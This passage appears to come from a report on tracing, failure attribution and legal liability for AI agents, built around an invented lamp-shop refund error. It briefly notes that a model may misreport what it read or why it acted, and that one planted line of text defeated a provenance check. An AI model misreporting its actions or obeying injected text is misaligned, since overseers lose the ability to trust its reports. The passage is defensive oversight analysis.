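Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* explains that when a server does use it, a separate authorization server issues short-lived tokens that work at only one MCP server. The July version also makes it harder to trick a client into sending its credentials to the wrong place. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now check the issuer's name whenever the authorization response includes one. Clients also must not reuse their credentials with a different authorization server.

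These rules protect each connection separately. A clerk's token for Langflow doesn't work at the payments company, which is good for security, so Langflow makes the second call with the shop's token. Both tokens are valid, but the second doesn't identify the clerk. A delegation token could carry the clerk's name to the payments company if Langflow forwarded the token and the payments company accepted it.

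The payments company can't support a different kind of token for every customer, so a common standard would help a lot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) says the initiative covers agents' identity, authorisation and protocols. It adds that NIST's more general frameworks for AI risk set goals for an organisation but deliberately don't specify where software should check an approval or what it must save as evidence, so developers who follow them still have to decide both.

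### How often records reveal the cause

Even with every span in hand, someone has to work out which step caused the failure. Researchers test software for this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes 184 such runs, which two multi-agent systems produced with GPT-4o. Each comes with a label for the earliest error that decided the outcome. If $e$ is the labelled step and $\hat{e}$ is the step the software picks, then

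$$\text{step accuracy} = P(\hat{e} = e)$$

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts step accuracy with agent accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it names the right agent, even if it names the wrong step. In the lamp refund, naming the flow's agent would be enough for agent accuracy. For step accuracy, the software would have to pick the second refund request, assuming the person who labelled the run chose that request rather than the payments company's slow reply.

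The best of the three initial methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recall. Later methods have improved on this approach:

- Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports better step accuracy than methods in which a language model reads the log, in 79% less time than the fastest of them.
- DeFA traces a failure backwards through the steps that depended on one another. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it had the highest accuracy for both agents and steps among the methods its developers compared.
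- EMFA, which models how errors spread, had the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

DeFA and EMFA both date from October 2026. Each leads only among the methods in its own comparison, so it isn't clear which is better. In the EMFA paper, every method was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. On some longer runs, EMFA became less reliable at naming the agent too.

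In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of the model that reads the log. They found that these signals only weakly distinguished the steps that caused failures from other steps, and they trained another program to draw out the difference. However, better analysis can't recover information that nobody recorded.

### What the software around a model must record

Shah and Kathrotia, two engineers at Google, argue that ordinary traces miss the moments when many failures begin. A trace usually lists calls to models and tools, but not the other steps in which the surrounding software moves information, such as shortening a conversation, saving something to memory or handing work to another agent. In one test they cite, programs that shortened conversations kept an average of 17% of the user's restrictions. A record of the restrictions before and after each shortening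 could have confirmed whether Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction that way.

They propose a record for eight kinds of transfer and tried it on 240 artificial runs. Half were normal, and the other half contained a planted fault, such as a dropped restriction or an approval that the software used again after undoing earlier work. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in normal runs | Faulty step found |
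|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Full transfer records | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 118 of 120 |

The links from each piece of text to its source were the most valuable part. Without them, the share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

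The 98.3% isn't comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to catch and knew where each one was. The test is good evidence that ordinary spans leave out necessary information, but we can't use it to predict success with live agents.

The surrounding software has to write these records itself and keep them where the agent can't change them, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of sources in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

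For actions that affect the outside world, Koch and Wellbrock list seven things to keep. Applied to the lamp refund, with some invented details, their list looks like this:

| What to keep | Example for order 4182 |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what authority | The clerk's name, the agent's ID and a limit of 100 dollars |
| The rule that applied, and the decision | Refund rule, version 3: a manager must approve |
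| What the software knew beforehand | One lamp at 80 dollars, no earlier refund |
| The exact action | Refund 80 dollars to the customer's card |
| Any approval or exception | The manager's name and the time |
| A reference in the other company's system | The payments company's refund number |
| A link to the trace | The trace ID |

The refund number matters most in this case. After the timeout, the record of the first request would have had no refund number. Shah and Kathrotia also propose counting how many times the software has used each approval, and a count of two for one approval would have exposed the error.

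Koch and Wellbrock based their list on 24 sources and a worked example, and did not run an experiment. In one of their hypothetical failures, an agent waits for approval and records that approval was given, but not who gave it. This resembles the gap in Langflow's Human Input.

### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and unread logs

A detailed record of what someone's agent does can also be a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that companies or governments could use such records for surveillance. They suggest collecting less about low-risk activities, and letting investigators see a person's name only for a compelling reason or after an independent party agrees. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping coded identifiers in the main log and storing the full text separately, under encryption or strict access rules. Both ideas reduce the number of people who can read a customer's complaint,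 though a company still has to store it.

Tracing can also leak data directly. Besides the trace ID, MCP reserves a field called `baggage`, which a program can use to send extra information down the chain of calls. If a developer put customers' email addresses there to make searches easier, every company that received the calls would also receive the addresses.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Some businesses pay for model services that keep no logs, and a payments company won't want to reveal how it detects fraud. The shop would need only the refund number, the time and the result to find the double payment, so the payments company could keep everything else private unless there were a formal investigation. The shop would still depend on the payments company to cooperate after something has gone wrong, so it should get the company's agreement beforehand.

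Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers needs about half a megabyte, plus the stored text. Writing a record took a median of 12 to 82 millionths of a second, depending on the kind of transfer. If an agent works from screenshots, the images from 1,000 transfers can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Checks that need another model call add to the cost. For a small shop, the largest cost would probably be the developer's time.

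The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can automatically record everything they do, but too quickly and in too much volume for traditional monitoring. Cloudflare's logs contained evidence of the Drift theft for days before anyone acted on it. More records would not help unless a program read them first.

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes rules that a program can check against a trace, during the run or afterwards, to find the first step that broke a rule. The lamp shop could use the rule "after a refund request times out, make no further refund on that order until someone has checked the first". Applying it before each call would have stopped the second refund. The paper reports no experiments, but checking a rule this simple requires little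 more than the order number and the result of the previous request.

Such a program also has to avoid false alarms. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, the false alarms from OpenTelemetry spans arose largely because the spans didn't show that somebody had approved the action. Recording each approval properly would give the manager fewer alerts to read.

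## Who answers in law for a wrong refund

Good records can show which program turned a small refund into a large one. Contracts and the law determine who bears the loss, and most of that law predates AI agents.

Suppose the lamp shop is in Germany. A customer who bought ten lamps at €90 each reports that one arrived broken. The customer should get €90 back but receives €900. The shop's agent sent the refund request through a connector that an outside company had made, and the payments company paid the refund from the shop's balance, so the shop has lost €810.

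The wrong refund could have come from the agent misreading the complaint and requesting a refund for the whole order, or from the connector adding a zero when it converted the agent's correct request for €90 into cents. The customer's bank statement would look the same in both cases, but the shop's chances of recovering the money from a supplier would be quite different.

### Why the software's act counts as the shop's

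In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. A refund request from the shop's software is therefore normally the shop's own request.

US statutes on electronic commerce lead to much the same result. Every state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The drafters wrote in 1999 with preset programs in mind, but in their comments they anticipated software that learns and left courts room to apply the definition to it.

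The Act can also help an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program, such as ordering 100 lamps instead of 10, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. A shop whose own program makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The best-known legal decision about a chatbot comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had told him that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the chatbot also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip.

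In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

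The decision has little formal weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. Business Law Today notes that this isn't a court, but still takes the decision as a reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for private lawyers, calls the analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, so courts would probably reach the same result.

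Moffatt's claim was about careless information, so Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance on the chatbot. The lamp shop's software moved money, which is different from giving information. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment on who bears the loss when an agent pays too much through another company's tool.

The tribunal's treatment of evidence may be the part of the case most useful to the shop. Air Canada relied on contract terms but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of the correct fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure and inferred that any evidence the airline held wouldn't have helped it. A shop that has deleted its traces could also be unable to support its defence.

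### Getting the money back from the customer

The shop's simplest claim is against the customer. Under German law, a person who receives money without a legal basis generally has to return it, and the customer was entitled to only €90 of the €900. The customer's main defence is to have spent the money in good faith on something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, in which case they may not have to repay it. This defence fails if the customer knew about the mistake, and almost anyone would notice a €900 refund for one lamp.

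In August 2020, Citibank made a much larger mistake, which led to a case in the US courts. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million of its own money. The three people who approved the payment had all misunderstood a setting in the software. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A district court let them keep it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022, partly because the size and timing of the payment should have made the lenders ask questions.

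The shop's position is weaker if the agent also wrote, "To apologise, we're refunding your whole order, and you can keep the other nine lamps." The customer could then argue that the shop made an offer and they accepted it.

German law sometimes lets a business cancel a statement that its software garbled. In a 2005 case before the Federal Court of Justice, a seller had priced a laptop at €2,650, but a data transfer error listed it online for €245. A customer bought it, and the court let the seller cancel the sale. A refund with an extra zero added by the connector resembles that case. A refund that is wrong because the agent misread the complaint is less similar, since the agent's message expressed exactly what it had concluded. German law doesn't normally let people cancel a contract merely because they reasoned badly, and a court might apply the same rule to the agent's reasoning.

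Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One side's right to cancel depended on whether the other knew of the mistake, and programs don't know things in the legal sense. The court examined what the programmer knew when writing the software, because those programs always gave the same output for the same input. This test would work badly for the lamp shop, whose developer never considered this complaint and couldn't have predicted the agent's answer.

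### What the suppliers' terms leave the shop

If the customer has disappeared or can't pay, the shop will look to its suppliers.

Langflow is the least promising target for a claim by the shop. Its MIT licence provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability, and Langflow worked as intended in both versions of the event. German courts don't enforce every such exclusion, since nobody can exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing in advance. But many German lawyers treat free software as a gift, and a donor is generally liable only for intent or gross negligence. The shop might therefore gain little even if a court rejected the exclusion.

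The shop does have a paid contract with its model provider. Such contracts usually don't guarantee that the model's output is correct. They also tend to cap damages, and in 2025 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms set the cap at the fees for the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a shop that had spent €300 on model calls in that period could recover no more than €300, even if it proved a breach. If German law governs the contract, a court may strike down standard terms that are too one-sided, even between two businesses. This helps the shop more when the provider was grossly negligent than when a model misread an email.

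The shop would find it harder to hold the company that runs a connector directory liable, because that company usually isn't a party to the deal between the shop and the connector's maker. A review before listing isn't a guarantee unless the directory's terms make it one. The shop would need a specific promise, such as a statement that the reviewer had tested refund amounts.

If the connector added the zero and the shop pays for the connector, the shop's best claim is against the connector's maker. A refund tool that multiplies amounts by ten is defective on any reasonable reading of the contract. The shop would have to prove that its agent requested €90 and that the payments company received a request for €900, so it needs both companies' records. The maker could reply that the shop had set no upper limit on refunds, and a German court can reduce damages when the claimant's carelessness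 contributed to the loss. If the connector was a volunteer's free package, the shop is in much the same position as with Langflow.

### When the customer loses money

If the agent refunds €9 instead of €90, or sends the €90 to a stranger, the customer has a simpler case than the shop did. The shop has agreed to refund €90 and still owes whatever the customer hasn't received. The customer doesn't have to find out which program made the mistake, and the licence and supplier contracts can't reduce the debt because the customer never agreed to them.

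If the agent charged the customer's saved card €900 instead of making a refund, EU payment rules would also help the customer. Banks normally have to return an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after they learn of it. The payments company would then usually reclaim the money from the shop. The customer would need more proof to recover any further loss, such as an overdraft fee.

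#### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will rarely help with a wrong refund. It lets a person who suffers certain kinds of harm from a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers software, whether the software runs on the customer's computer or on a company's servers. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person.

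The directive covers three kinds of loss:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

A missing €90 is none of these. The shop's €810 falls outside the directive for the same reason, and also because only natural persons can claim. The directive fits the deleted inbox better. A person could claim if defective software permanently destroyed their family photographs, but would have little to claim if a free backup restored everything.

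Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's connector on GitHub would normally qualify. Langflow is a harder case, because IBM maintains it and sells support for it. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. A business that develops software for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, so a shop that assembles its own flow might be one.

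The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The older directive of 1985 still covers earlier products. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't sue another private party on the basis of the new directive alone. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

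### When the agent decides on credit

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, but a refund agent ordinarily isn't one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III is exhaustive, and refunds for lamps aren't on it. Some lighter duties still apply. The shop must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious.

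The position changes if the shop lets customers pay in instalments and has the agent decide who qualifies, because evaluating a person's creditworthiness is on the list. The Commission's draft defines this as assessing whether someone is able and willing to pay, which may involve their income or payment history.

The draft connects the credit category to essential services, which include loans and credit in general but not "leisure/travel loans". An instalment plan for a decorative lamp may or may not count as essential. The shop would be unwise to rely on its plans being non-essential, because the provider has to show that its system is intended only for non-essential services. The category excludes systems that assess only companies and systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

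The shop can't avoid the classification by adding an approval step, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, according to the European Commission's draft. Human involvement can help to show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and is therefore exempt. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and assessing somebody's payment history would normally be profiling. Having one flow calculate a score and another make the decision doesn't help either, because the draft treats linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. The draft is dated 19 May 2026, and its details could still change.

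#### The shop as provider and deployer

*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes three layers in the Act: companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that provide AI systems, and deployers. The shop would be both the provider of an AI system, because it built the credit flow and put it into service under its own name, and the deployer, because it uses the flow.

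Buying a finished product wouldn't necessarily avoid this. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the current text of that article, lists three ways someone else can become the provider: putting their name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A shop that bought a general customer-service agent and used it to decide who gets credit would fall into the last category.

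The agent's original maker would then have to give the shop technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. Makers of general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to specify this, so a shop should check the agent's terms and documentation before building anything.

#### Logs and oversight

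Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists what the logs must make possible, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It specifies entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the names of those who verified a match. A credit system therefore isn't expressly required to record who approved a refusal. The shop should record it anyway, since it will need to show somebody competent was in charge.

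Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also includes a duty to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Many approval prompts may not be enough for this, because Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands late in their sessions. A stop control must bring the system to "a safe state". If the credit flow were stopped after the agent had emailed an acceptance but before it had recorded the loan, somebody would still have to finish or withdraw the offer.

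*Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who isn't allowed to reverse the agent's decision wouldn't meet that description. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Langflow normally deletes its log of authorisation decisions after 90 days, so the shop should extend that period if the log forms part of its records. The connector maker's logs are probably outside the shop's control, so the shop would have to secure access to them by contract.

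#### Suppliers and the open-source exception

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. For the shop's credit flow, the rule would probably work like this:

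| Supplier | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|
| Company that sells access to a model | Yes |
| Company that publishes a general-purpose model under an open-source licence | Yes, because the exception doesn't cover such models |
| Volunteer who publishes a connector under an open-source licence | No |
| Company that runs a connector as a commercial service | Yes |
| IBM, if the shop downloads Langflow free of charge | Probably not |
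| IBM, if the shop pays for Langflow support | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because another recital of the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes AI components from the open-source exceptions if their makers earn money from them, including through technical support. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page encourages developers of exempt tools to document them anyway, for example with model cards. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a separate exemption in Article 2(12) for whole AI systems under open-source licences, but this exemption excludes high-risk systems.

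The exception relieves only the volunteer of a duty. If the connector mishandles applicants' data, the shop still has to answer for its system and cannot demand the volunteer's help. It can at least read the connector's code, which a commercial supplier might not allow.

#### When these duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally covered only once its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. It isn't obvious when weekly edits to a flow amount to a significant design change.

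The same regulation introduced fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to sign supplier agreements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, it is the lower of the two.

The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others for high-risk systems.

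A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses doesn't have to wait until 2027, because EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. From 20 November 2026, the revised consumer credit directive also requires member states to let consumers obtain an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.

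Data protection law lets people claim damages for breaches of its rules. The AI Act relies mainly on authorities and fines, and doesn't create its own right to damages. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive meant to make claims over AI easier to prove.

### What California no longer lets a defendant argue

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses a narrower point. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law would have ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

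If the shop's customer sued the shop, the model provider or the connector's maker in California, the defendant couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had chosen the wrong amount on its own.

The law doesn't let the shop argue that its agent made the decision by itself. The shop could still argue that its software didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly or wholly at fault. On causation, for example, it could say that its agent requested a refund of 90 and the connector sent 900. The connector's maker could answer that the shop had given the agent a token with no limit on refunds.

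AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so the customer still needs an existing one, such as breach of contract. A negligence claim may fail when the only loss is money. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that a borrower could not sue a bank for negligence over how it handled requests to modify a loan, because their relationship was based on a contract. For the same reason, a customer seeking a missing refund should rely on the contract with the shop.

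### Who should bear the loss

The first argument for leaving the loss with the deployer is that it had control. The shop chose to automate refunds, gave the agent its token and could have set a maximum. Unlike the model provider and the connector's maker, it knows that a lamp costs €90. It also keeps the savings when the agent works well. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of care. On that view, the shop shouldn't do better in court because it used software instead of an employee.

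The opposing argument is that the shop has less control than it appears to, because it can't inspect a commercial model and had to accept the provider's terms as written. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a software defect, that is often the maker. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 similarly sought to move liability for insecure software from users to companies that neglect reasonable precautions. It made an exception for open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products.

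The maker of the connector that adds a zero should bear the loss, at least if it charges for the connector, because it can find the fault for far less money than the shops can. Suppose 2,000 shops use the connector, and the maker could have found the fault with €4,000 of testing. If each shop tested the connector itself at a cost of €100, they would spend €200,000 in total, and some would still miss the fault.

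If the refund was wrong because the agent misread the complaint, however, the shop should normally bear the loss, unless the provider knew of a specific fault and didn't disclose it. No provider can promise that its model will interpret every complaint correctly. A provider that had to cover every resulting refund would pass the cost on to its customers, including those who only summarise documents. The shop can limit its losses with an hour's work by capping refunds at the price of the damaged item.

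Makers can still influence how often deployers get this right. With little effort, a maker could build a refund connector that won't run until somebody enters a maximum amount. If the maker instead ships the connector with no limit and leaves the setting in a menu that few people open, it seems fair for the maker to share the loss, even when the agent chose the amount.

Paying the customer first and dividing the loss afterwards works reasonably well for larger companies. It works less well for a small shop, because hiring a lawyer and a technical expert to recover €810 is not worthwhile. The shop will often bear the loss even if it has a good claim. A contract requiring the connector's maker to reimburse the shop for proven errors up to a modest sum, without a lawsuit, would probably help more than a wider right to sue.

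Sometimes neither company's records will show where the extra zero came from. The shop would then normally lose, since a claimant has to prove its case. That is fair if the shop switched off its own traces, but not if the connector's maker kept no record of the requests it sent. A court could then draw an inference against the maker, as Rivers did against Air Canada. A contract could also settle this in advance by making whoever fails to keep the agreed records bear the loss.
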